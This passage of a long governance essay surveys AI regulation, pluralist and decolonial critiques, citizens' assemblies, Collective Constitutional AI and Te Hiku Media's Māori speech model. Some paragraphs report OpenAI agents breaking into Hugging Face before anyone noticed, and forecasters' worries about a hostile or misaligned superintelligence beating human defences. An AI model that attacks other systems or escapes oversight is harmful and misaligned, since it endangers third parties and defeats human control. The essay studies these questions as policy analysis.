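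Four days later California sued OpenAI, claiming that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The case concerns an attack that has already happened, with an identifiable victim. OpenAI also gets a detailed accusation, time to answer it and a right to appeal, none of which Anthropic had in June. Neither lawsuit had produced a ruling by the end of November, and judges may reject either one.

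### Appeals to the world

Proponents of a world authority have gained the least. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Companies gained a little standing by signing alongside governments, but the call gave nobody the power to enforce anything.

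Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). The UN already has a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither can give orders to a developer. Given Sears's history, we would expect these limits while the two strongest AI powers see each other as rivals.

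### Which decisions fit the critics' account

| Decision | Who gained power | Main reason given | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Commerce Department, to demand reports | Safety and national security | Courts, and the next president, who revoked it |
| British institute | Government testers, who can't compel anyone | Extreme risks, later security | Companies, by refusing tests, and Parliament |
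| EU AI Act | European Commission | Health, safety, rights and systemic risk | Companies in court, and elected legislators |
| SB 53, 2025 | California's attorney general and emergency office | Catastrophic risk | Companies in court, and the legislature |
| Export controls and secret framework, 2026 | Commerce Department, White House and National Security Agency | National security | Courts in principle, but with little information |
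| Company pauses, 2026 | Companies, which already had the power | Security and alignment | Nobody outside, in practice |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Nobody | Safety and security | Signatories, by ignoring it |

The critics are right that a danger can help a few people take control of AI without public consent, as the American government did in 2026, but they are wrong about which danger. The secret and hurried decisions came from officials who were thinking about hackers and foreign rivals, under a president who thought the risk of extinction was a hoax. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento, who acted openly because of catastrophic risk, published rules that companies can challenge in court.

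The British institute and the company pauses support a narrower version of the critics' case. In both, people who take extreme risk seriously decide what counts as dangerous, and outsiders have little say. Their authority extends to knowledge and to the companies' own products, but not to making rules for everyone else.

Years of talk about extinction may have made officials more willing to treat AI as a security matter of any kind, although the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was already doing so in 2019. The best evidence would be the drafts and messages in which officials explained to one another why they were acting, but the administration is withholding those Protect Democracy requested.

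## Democratic and pluralist proposals, and how they have fared in trials

A few officials and executives made most of the important decisions about frontier models in 2026. Pluralists think this is partly because people mistakenly see intelligence as a single thing and assume that more of it is always better. On that view, it makes sense to give money and authority to the few people closest to producing it. Pluralists argue that there are many kinds of intelligence and many reasonable ideas of a good life, so no small group can know enough to choose for everyone.

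### One intelligence or many

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views that AI researchers hold, often without saying so. Realists think that one universal capacity underlies all intelligent behaviour, that science can discover it, and that we can rank people, animals and machines by how much of it they have. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each of which makes sense only in the surroundings where it developed. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking how far they have walked and in which direction, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest.

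The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave realism a mathematical form in 2007. They defined an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of how well it does in every possible environment:

*intelligence = sum over all environments of (weight of the environment × the agent's expected success in it).*

Pluralists object that somebody has to choose the weight given to each environment. Suppose an ant scores 0.9 in the desert and 0.1 in the forest, and a bird scores 0.3 and 0.8. If the two environments count equally, the bird ranks as more intelligent, by 0.55 to 0.50. If the desert counts for 70%, the ant ranks higher, by 0.66 to 0.45.

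However, the weights don't matter if one agent does better at everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence soon, points out that size is also hard to define, since a snake can be longer than a person and much lighter, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. AI in late 2026 was somewhere between these two cases. It could outdo nearly everyone at programming and mathematics, but METR's staff found none of its designs for new evaluations useful.

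Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism, which is that the word "intelligence" no longer explains anything if it covers every way of coping with an environment. They suggest asking about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others. That is good advice for regulators, who could test whether a model can break into a hospital's computers without deciding whether it is intelligent.

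The two views still tend to lead to different policies. Realists favour rules triggered by a model's general capability, including licences and global institutions, because they expect one kind of system to become dangerous in every domain. Pluralists favour separate rules for medicine, policing or hiring, written with the people affected. Oldenburg and colleagues give the EU's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach, but its legislators also added rules based on computing power, so they evidently thought the two approaches were compatible.

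### The case against building a central planner

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) used this view of intelligence to criticise the AI industry. They argued that leading companies had set out to build machines that compete with people and work without them, and that this leads to centralisation. Developers who measure success by what a machine can do alone have reason to put as much money as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, where about 150 employees worked on the language model GPT-3. They roughly estimated that this was as much money per person as the Soviet planning agency controlled in 1975.

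Some pluralists think AI developers will fail as Soviet planners did, because people at the centre can't see enough of what is happening elsewhere. Planners therefore pursue a few things they can measure and damage others they can't. People also want different things and change their minds, so there is no fixed list of human values for a machine to maximise. These pluralists want communities to keep deciding what technology is for, within the limits of human rights.

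They propose building systems that complement people, giving more people a say in the goals, and supporting many technical approaches that can learn from one another. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. People were never good at this, so AlphaFold gave medical researchers a new tool without replacing them. They also want companies to pay people for the data they supply and to report whether a product puts wealth and decisions in fewer hands.

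Five years later, part of this argument has held up poorly. They wrote that the dominant approach "consistently fails to deliver on its promise of prosperity", but it has since produced models that do a day or more of a programmer's work. One of them, the economist Daron Acemoglu, told Fortune (2026) in August that he still saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. Their worry about who benefits has held up better. International Business Times (December 2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, reported that pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of gross domestic income, although AI is only one possible cause.

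The comparison with Soviet planning also has limits. AI companies compete, and a customer who dislikes one model can use another, whereas Soviet citizens could not choose a different five-year plan. The comparison would fit a merged national project much better than today's industry.

Some pluralists go further and deny that these models are agents. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes them as ways for people to use information that other people have produced, much like print and markets. This description is useful for a chatbot that summarises a library, but less so for the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because whatever we call them, they made plans and carried them out.

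Siddarth and colleagues agree with proponents of existential-risk arguments on more than their tone suggests. They think powerful autonomous systems are dangerous and want limited systems that stay closely tied to human institutions. But their paper doesn't explain who would stop a company that built the dangerous kind anyway.

### When many centres work better than one

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades studying how people manage things they share, such as fishing grounds and irrigation canals. Standard theory predicted that each user would take too much unless a government or a private owner took control. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) describes experiments in which people took less, and earned more together, once they could talk to one another, even though nobody could enforce their promises. Her large studies of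 Nepalese irrigation systems and of forests around the world also challenged the assumption that governments always manage resources better than the people who use them.

Ostrom used the word polycentric for arrangements with many overlapping centres of decision-making. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) claims that governing AI this way would let different places try different rules and find out sooner what works, and would mean that anyone who wants to bend the rules has to win over several bodies instead of one. If one city requires audits of hiring software and another bans the software, a third can compare the results before deciding. This is still mostly theory for AI, and the paper calls for standard measures for comparing such experiments.

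Ostrom's villagers also had advantages that AI regulators often lack. They knew one another, could see who was taking too much water, and could correct a bad rule the next season. An AI company can train a model in secret, and nobody can recall a model once many people have downloaded it.

At the international level, Cihon and colleagues compared central and fragmented arrangements using the history of trade, environmental and security agreements.

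| Consideration | Which way it points | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization |
| Cost of taking part | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements strain the budgets of poorer states |
| Speed | Many bodies | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, but 91 months among 125 countries from 1986 |
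| Membership or strictness | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Choice of forum | Either | Rich countries moved patent rules to a forum that suited them, but campaigners also left a stalled forum and won a ban on landmines |
| Coordination | Either | The ozone treaty encouraged chemicals that warm the climate, but separate trade agreements gradually merged into one system |

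The considerations in the table can't be added up, because each matters more for some problems than for others. Slow negotiations are a serious drawback if the technology changes every few months. A weak agreement that includes every country might be fine for sharing accident reports but useless for stopping a dangerous project.

Having many institutions doesn't guarantee that many people are represented. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) cites a study that mapped more than a hundred AI governance institutions and found them concentrated in Europe, with no hierarchy and little division of labour. China proposed WAICO in 2025. States that dislike existing institutions often create rival ones, so an organisation meant to bring everyone together can become another competitor.

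Whether having many centres of authority makes people safer depends on how they are connected. Separate jurisdictions give a reckless developer more places to try. Suppose 20 countries each have an inspector who would stop a dangerous project 95% of the time. If someone attempts one such project in each country, the chance that the inspectors stop all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Overlapping jurisdictions give other people more chances to object. If a single project needs approval from three independent inspectors, each of whom misses the danger 20% of the time, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. The 0.8% figure holds only if the inspectors' mistakes are independent, which they may not be if the inspectors all use the same tests or depend on the same funder.

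Governance by many centres is therefore well suited to checking developers' safety claims and to setting rules for schools, hiring, policing and medical advice, where most of the harm is local and people can correct mistakes. It is badly suited to preventing a disaster that a single project anywhere could cause, because every country able to host the project has to follow the same limit, even if many bodies help to write and enforce it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), which favours distributed systems, concedes that "decentralization alone guarantees nothing".

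The limit that most needs every country's agreement is also the hardest to negotiate. Max argues that overlapping institutions can govern commercial AI but not strategic AI, which rival blocs such as NATO and China develop internally. Those blocs have the same reasons to refuse a central authority.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think trying to keep dangerous AI in a few hands is the wrong approach. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the harm from accidents, attacks and surprises, whatever their source.

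A criminal can use AI to write an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. The model can't distinguish this fraud from marketing, because both involve writing a persuasive message. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely less on the model's refusal and more on spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would screen orders for the materials an attacker needs. These defences also work against people who don't use AI, or who use a model from a country with no safety rules.

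In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups. The first strengthens democracy, the free press and labour markets. The second builds knowledge and skill, for example by requiring transparency and hiring technical experts in government. The third includes early-warning systems, accident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that these three groups would be worthwhile however powerful AI becomes. The fourth includes freely downloadable models and several competing regulators, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

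They object that restriction depends on a single barrier. As training gets cheaper, governments would need ever harsher controls to maintain it. If everyone relied on a few permitted models, a flaw in one could also affect everyone, just as worms spread through millions of Windows computers in the 2000s.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds a test for when government action counts as extraordinary. The criteria are whether a measure acts against harms not yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Under this test, the more criteria a measure meets, the stronger its justification should be. The Commerce Department's letter that took two of Anthropic's models offline met all three.

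In a 2025 reply to the original essay, the AI Futures Project objected that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at how slowly hospitals and courts adopt AI, when the most aggressive users set the pace. While hospitals were still evaluating official tools, doctors were asking ChatGPT about their patients. The forecasters argued that AI companies would be quickest of all to use AI in their own research, and that this could produce systems ordinary defences can't handle. A good password stops a casual thief but not a determined intelligence agency, and they expected a hostile superintelligence to be more like the agency. They added that defensive AI wouldn't help if it were misaligned too.

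They also questioned whether spreading AI widely makes it easier to respond to a shock, since a government that wants to cut off terrorists' funding would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Still, they called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", because both sides want transparency, accident reports, whistleblower protection and international cooperation.

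By late 2026, the forecasters had been more accurate about the speed of progress. AI companies did adopt AI first, and Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that a system that took instructions too literally or broke the law would fail early tests, and that people would shut it down and redesign it before trusting it with anything important. The attack on Hugging Face partly contradicts this, because OpenAI's agents were already capable enough to break into another company by the time anyone noticed. But OpenAI's pauses afterwards suggest that the correction they expected did happen, though late.

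The case against relying on restriction has held up better. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best freely downloadable model was only about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026. For hacking, Epoch AI found a longer gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Keeping a model from the public may therefore give defenders about half a year before attackers have something similar.

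That half-year is valuable only if defenders use it, and so far many have not. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a review of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found in other people's software. Only 217 of them, about 4%, had been fixed, and another 4,866 had been reported to the people responsible. AI helps defenders find flaws, but somebody still has to fix them, often an unpaid volunteer or a hospital with a small IT department.

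In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that American government is bad at building resilience. Resilience needs legislators, agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, and too many of them can delay it. This is awkward for pluralists, who want several bodies to have a veto, because vetoes that make a system hard to capture can also stop it from improving its defences.

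The two strategies are easier to combine than the debate suggests. Governments could delay the release of the most dangerous models and use the time to repair hospitals' computers. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's main premise but argues that their policies may still be right, because rapid progress makes it more urgent for defenders to have good AI. Resilience can't replace restriction in every case, though. No preparation would help against a system that could defeat all the defences at once, and the two sides disagree about that possibility.

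### Letting the public write a chatbot's rules

Pluralists also want ordinary people to take part in decisions. Cremer and Kemp, for example, proposed citizens' assemblies on risky technologies. Several organisations have tried involving the public in decisions about AI. One of the best-documented trials began in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which Siddarth co-founded, tested whether the public could write the rules for an AI model.

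Anthropic trains its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. The company's staff had written the existing list when Huang, Siddarth and colleagues produced another, which they describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

The organisers first recruited about 1,000 American adults through a survey company, balancing the sample by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements, such as suggestions that the AI should be impartial or should not give dangerous advice, and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. The organisers removed duplicates and statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or unworkable.

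Software then sorted the participants into groups that voted alike, and found two. To keep the larger group from dictating the result, the organisers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of support in both groups. A statement supported by 80% of the first group and 75% of the second would score 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, while one supported by 98% of the first and 40% of the second would score only 0.39. If the first group contained four-fifths of the participants, the lower-scoring statement would win a simple vote by 86% to 79%.

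The organisers rewrote the highest-scoring statements as principles and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The public's model did as well in tests of language and mathematics as a similar model trained on Anthropic's list, and people rated it about as helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, including race and disability.

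The trial was good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but it was weaker evidence about democracy, for two reasons. Anthropic did not replace its constitution with the public's, although in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights that came from the trial. And the participants were all Americans, while people use Claude all over the world.

The method is also biased, because scoring statements by agreement across groups leaves out whatever divides people, and those are often the questions that most need a political decision. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) examines where participatory projects preserve people's differences and where they compress them, at stages from defining the problem to retiring the system. A company can open one of these stages to the public and still keep most of its power by choosing what to ask. Anthropic, for example, asked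 people what rules a chatbot should follow, but not whether to build a more powerful one, who should profit from it or when to switch it off.

### Assemblies that advise governments

Siddarth and colleagues had praised the Taiwanese government's public deliberation websites, which more than half of the country's 24 million people had used. In 2024 the digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on an "alignment assembly" about AI and false information online. Taiwanese people were seeing many advertisements that used faked videos of celebrities to promote fraudulent investments.

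The ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. From those who volunteered, it selected about 450 people who roughly reflected the population. They met online on 23 March in groups of about ten, using software that gave each person a turn to speak, and asked experts questions. According to Tang, one group wanted platforms to treat advertisements without a verified sender as probable scams, another wanted platforms to repay the victims, and more than 85% of participants supported the combined proposals.

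In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers and can make the platforms share liability for victims' losses. This is probably the strongest example of an assembly on AI influencing a law, but the assembly was not the only cause. A 2023 law had already required platforms to verify investment advertisers, and fraud was so unpopular that legislators had plenty of reason to act without the assembly. Tang's figure also comes from the organiser's side.

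Taiwan's example weakens the objection that deliberation is too slow for AI. The country went from the assembly to a law in less than four months, which is roughly how long METR now finds AI's time horizon takes to double. That is quick for a legislature but too slow for an emergency that lasts a weekend. An assembly could still help by deciding beforehand who may order an emergency shutdown, how long it may last and who must explain it afterwards.

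Two British citizens' juries show why pluralists want separate rules for separate uses of AI. In 2019, researchers and the country's data protection regulator gathered 18 people in Coventry and 18 in Manchester for five days each. Jurors had to choose between accurate AI systems that were hard to explain and less accurate systems whose decisions could be explained. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. A single national standard on explanations would have gone against their preferences in either the two medical cases or the other two. The regulator included the point that context matters in its guidance for organisations that use AI.

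Other assemblies have achieved less. In early 2024, while Belgium chaired meetings of EU governments, its foreign ministry convened 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. They produced recommendations for European leaders, but negotiators had already settled the text of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could influence only later priorities. Advisory bodies often have little influence because officials can ignore their recommendations. Governments could give assemblies more influence, without letting them make laws, by convening them before drafting starts and requiring ministers to answer each recommendation in public.

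Pluralists who want the public to decide can't rule out the central control they fear in advance, because an assembly may recommend it. In November 2023, the British organisation Connected by Data selected 11 people to follow events around the government's AI Safety Summit. They called for a global governing body for AI, though they wanted citizens to sit alongside governments and experts. A panel this small can't represent a country, but its recommendation fits the mild preference for international rules that Lundgren and Tallberg found in several of the countries they surveyed.

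These trials show that randomly chosen people can understand difficult questions about AI and give useful answers. But none of the trials asked people to stop a company from training a frontier model, and no assembly had the power to do so. It is still unknown whether a government would obey an assembly when billions of dollars or a lead over China was at stake.

### A ban that the public would have to lift

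The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence and would give the public a say in whether to lift it. Lifting the ban would require both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" on safety, so public support would not be enough while scientists still thought the technology unsafe.

More than 100,000 people have signed the statement. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. These people would disagree about almost any detailed law. The statement shows that someone can consider the danger extreme and still refuse to leave the decision to experts, a combination that O'Sullivan's account of urgency makes seem unlikely.

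The statement leaves important terms undefined. "The public" could mean Americans, the citizens of countries with leading AI companies, or everyone on Earth. Its support could be judged by an opinion poll, a referendum, a vote in an elected legislature or a citizens' assembly, and these could give different answers. In a poll that the institute commissioned, 64% of 2,000 American adults said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. This is evidence of support for caution, but it would be strange for an organisation that campaigns for a ban to also run the poll that decides when the ban ends. Companies could also spend heavily to win public support.

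Under the statement, ending the ban would require the public's consent, but starting it would not. Governments could impose the ban by treaty, ordinary legislation or emergency order, and the statement doesn't specify which. Enforcement would require inspectors with power over data centres in many countries, so the proposal needs much of the central authority that pluralists distrust. An assembly could set limits on the inspectors and review their work, but it couldn't carry out the inspections itself.

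The conditions would also shift the burden of persuasion onto companies that want to build superintelligence. At present, they can keep trying unless somebody stops them, so public indifference helps them. Under the ban, they would have to wait until enough people had actively agreed, so indifference would be enough to block them.

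## Decolonial and Indigenous proposals, and the examples they rest on

The Future of Life Institute's call for a ban leaves unclear who counts as "the public". Decolonial scholars similarly question who counts as "humanity" in appeals to protect it from extinction. They suspect that powerful people who speak for humanity usually mean people like themselves, so they begin their own arguments with peoples whose societies others have already destroyed. Some Indigenous organisations have controlled data through their own systems for years, so part of the decolonial alternative already exists.

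### Coloniality in data, labour and testing

The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used the word "coloniality" for patterns of power that colonial rule created and that lasted after it ended. After independence, a former colony's courts may still use the coloniser's language, settlers' descendants may still own the best land, and its universities may still treat European thought as the standard. Quijano traced this power through four areas of life: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge.

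In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) applied decolonial ideas to AI. They compared technology companies to metropoles, the centres from which empires ruled, and consumers and civil society to the periphery. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, so the criticism came partly from inside a leading AI company.

They drew on scholars who compare personal data to colonised land, because companies take the data from people and profit from it on terms those people didn't set. They also pointed to the "ghost workers" who label the examples AI systems learn from, often for very low pay and in places with weak labour laws. They conceded that this work also brings income and flexible hours.

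The proposals' most concrete examples are of testing. The British consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. New Zealand's government first aimed an algorithm for child welfare decisions at Māori, the country's Indigenous people. Sending risky practices to places with less protection is called "ethics dumping".

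These cases show organisations experimenting on people who are poorly placed to object. They are weaker evidence that colonial history is the cause, since a company looking for lax rules would go wherever it found them. Mohamed and colleagues reply that history helps explain where the rules are lax, and they cite research linking present inequality to past colonial activity. They also note that many ghost workers live in former colonies. But most of the world's poor live there too, so an employer looking only for low wages would hire many of the same people.

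Kenya passed a data protection act in 2019, which was the remedy it needed if weak law is the whole problem. If the problem is coloniality, the act will achieve much less as long as foreign firms own the platforms and foreign governments write the technical standards. The three authors themselves warn against dividing the world too neatly into "the West and the rest".

### Whose world is ending

Mohamed and colleagues also criticised the Asilomar principles, an early set of guidelines from 2017, for focusing on autonomous weapons and the safety of AGI. They agreed that both issues were critical, but objected that the guidelines left out the people who would suffer first, such as those in conflict zones in developing countries.

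Others object to the idea of a coming apocalypse itself. In *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) ask of the popular literature on human extinction, "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" They argue that writers in this genre claim to protect humanity's future but mainly want to secure a future for white people. *Whose Apocalypse?* likewise describes popular Western stories about the end of the world as a form of "white property", because they treat the future as belonging to the West.

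The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte has pointed out that many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. After 1492, conquest, forced labour and disease killed most of the people of the Americas, and languages, religions and governments disappeared. In Bostrom's classification this was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity survived. Someone whose nation disappeared might reasonably ask why Bostrom puts that loss in a lower category.

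Political Theology Network's *the end of this world portends the birth of a new one* draws a more hopeful lesson from Whyte. Many Indigenous peoples survived these conditions and restored their religious lives, so they know something about living through a collapse that people who have only imagined one do not. In *The End of the World, for Whom?*, a writer on climate change makes the point more angrily, saying that "a few white men from a few white nations" made nearly all the decisions that led to the present danger.

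Much of this is persuasive as a criticism of how people talk about humanity. Most peoples have not chosen Bostrom's posthuman future, for example. The charge about white futures fits some writers better than others, though, and it is a claim about motives, which reading texts can't settle. The objection also gives no reason to think the danger is small. A machine that killed everyone would also kill the descendants of colonised peoples, who would have had very little say in building it.

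A decolonial critic can accept all of that and still worry about how governments might respond. If preventing extinction outweighs everything else, a government might feel entitled to take a community's water for a data centre that does safety research, or to override the community's control of its own records. Critics disagree, however, about whether to reject apocalyptic language. *Apocalypse from Below* describes a long tradition of treating apocalyptic politics as inherently authoritarian, and a recent group of theorists who want to reclaim it, since an oppressed people may have good reasons to want the present order to end.

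### Who takes part in global AI governance

In September 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI reported which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Another 118 had joined none, and most of these were in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

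Belonging to an international body does not guarantee influence over its decisions. India, Indonesia and South Africa are all G20 members, but they thought the Osaka Track, a declaration on data flows at the 2019 summit, ignored their priorities. They therefore refused to sign it, but this did not change its contents.

The UN has since created two bodies open to a wider range of countries. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. The members come from all five UN regional groups. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel.

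The panel's first report, the *Preliminary Report*, was released on 1 July and covers human rights, child safety and the economy as well as security. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing abilities. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa warned that humanity would not get the benefits AI promises if it stayed on its present course. So a panel chosen partly for geographical balance took both extreme risks and present harms seriously, though the statement about catastrophe came from Bengio, a co-chair who had held that view for years.

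Governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. In climate assessments, by contrast, governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries, which gives poorer states more say but makes the reports take six or seven years.

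The rule against government influence on the panel still leaves room for other interests. Four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology firms. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties don't show that anyone changed a finding. But a poor country with no large AI firms or wealthy foundations has few ways to influence the panel except through its government, so the rule limits it more than it limits the United States.

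The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which all UN members can take part. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The 118 absent countries can now speak there, but the dialogue can't make binding rules.

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the latest in the series of summits that Britain had begun and the first held in the Global South. The British summit had focused on safety, while India's emphasised access to computing power, skills and useful applications. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. As a large developing country setting the agenda, India asked mainly for a bigger share of AI, whereas many decolonial scholars want restraint.

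### Rules for controlling Indigenous data

Indigenous peoples can exercise sovereignty over their data without a seat at a summit. The best-known rules for doing so began in 1998 with a Canadian health survey of First Nations, Indigenous peoples distinct from the Inuit and Métis. Researchers had often studied these communities without helping them, and had sometimes harmed them. Cathryn George, representing the Association of Iroquois and Allied Indians at a meeting of the survey's steering committee, suggested the initials OCA, for ownership, control and access. The committee soon added possession, making the acronym OCAP.

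Under OCAP, a community collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns personal information. It controls that information from collection to destruction, and it can see data about its members no matter who holds the data. Possession means physically holding the data. *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* (2022), published by FNIGC, the centre that looks after the principles, describes possession as the way a community asserts and protects its ownership.

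Suppose a university wants to use AI to predict diabetes in a First Nation. Under OCAP, the researchers would consult the community before designing the study, and the community could reject a question, forbid a second use of the records or require approval of the results before publication. The community can cut off access immediately if the records are on its own server, but has to rely on a contract if they are on the university's computers.

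OCAP is a set of principles, so its legal force comes mostly from the agreements that communities sign with researchers. Each of Canada's more than 600 First Nations communities can interpret the principles in its own way. Some researchers have called OCAP an obstacle. Universities and others misapplied the term so often that the First Nations centre registered it as a trademark in 2015.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 for Indigenous peoples everywhere. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles complement the rules of the open-data movement, which encourages scientists to make data easy to find and reuse. A drug company can reuse an open map of rare medicinal plants as easily as a botanist can, and under CARE, people must also consider who benefits from the map and who had the authority to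 share it.

Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori network in New Zealand, has published its own principles, including *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. An owner can usually sell what they own, whereas a guardian has a duty to ancestors and descendants to look after it. The most detailed working example in AI is based on this idea.

### From consent to use at Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, has archived its broadcasts since 1990. It wanted software to transcribe spoken Māori, a language that declined sharply between 1900 and 1950 and that governments had tried to replace with English.

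Part of the money for Te Hiku's speech research came from political claims over colonisation. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims under the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown, agreed that the Māori language was a treasure. Māori later claimed an interest in radio frequencies, and Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, credits a claim over the 4G mobile spectrum with paying for the research.

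The station needed recordings with matching text. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how staff first explained the project to elders, who agreed to read phrases aloud. The staff then opened it to everyone through a campaign called Kōrero Māori. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, for a total of more than 300 hours of speech. They contributed under a Kaitiakitanga licence that commits Te Hiku to using the recordings only for the benefit of Māori.

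Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, describe how language specialists then check the transcriptions and decide whether each recording is suitable for training or testing a model. The specialists can remove offensive material and hold back knowledge that is not meant for everyone. The share of words the model got wrong fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the engineers adopted a newer design.

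Engineers then trained a new version of the model to fix a fault that dropped text when a second person began speaking. The new version made fewer errors overall, but the specialists noticed that it no longer transcribed the local accent reliably. In the far north, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakamua* (forward) sounds like "hakamua". Earlier versions had spelt such words correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

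The team refused to release the model because it failed the people it was built for, however good its average score. They could tolerate another new fault, confusion between two small words that mark tense, because the sentences were still grammatical. They suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h". Adding about 90 hours of Kōrero Māori recordings, which include many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switches between languages solved the problem and reduced the errors further.

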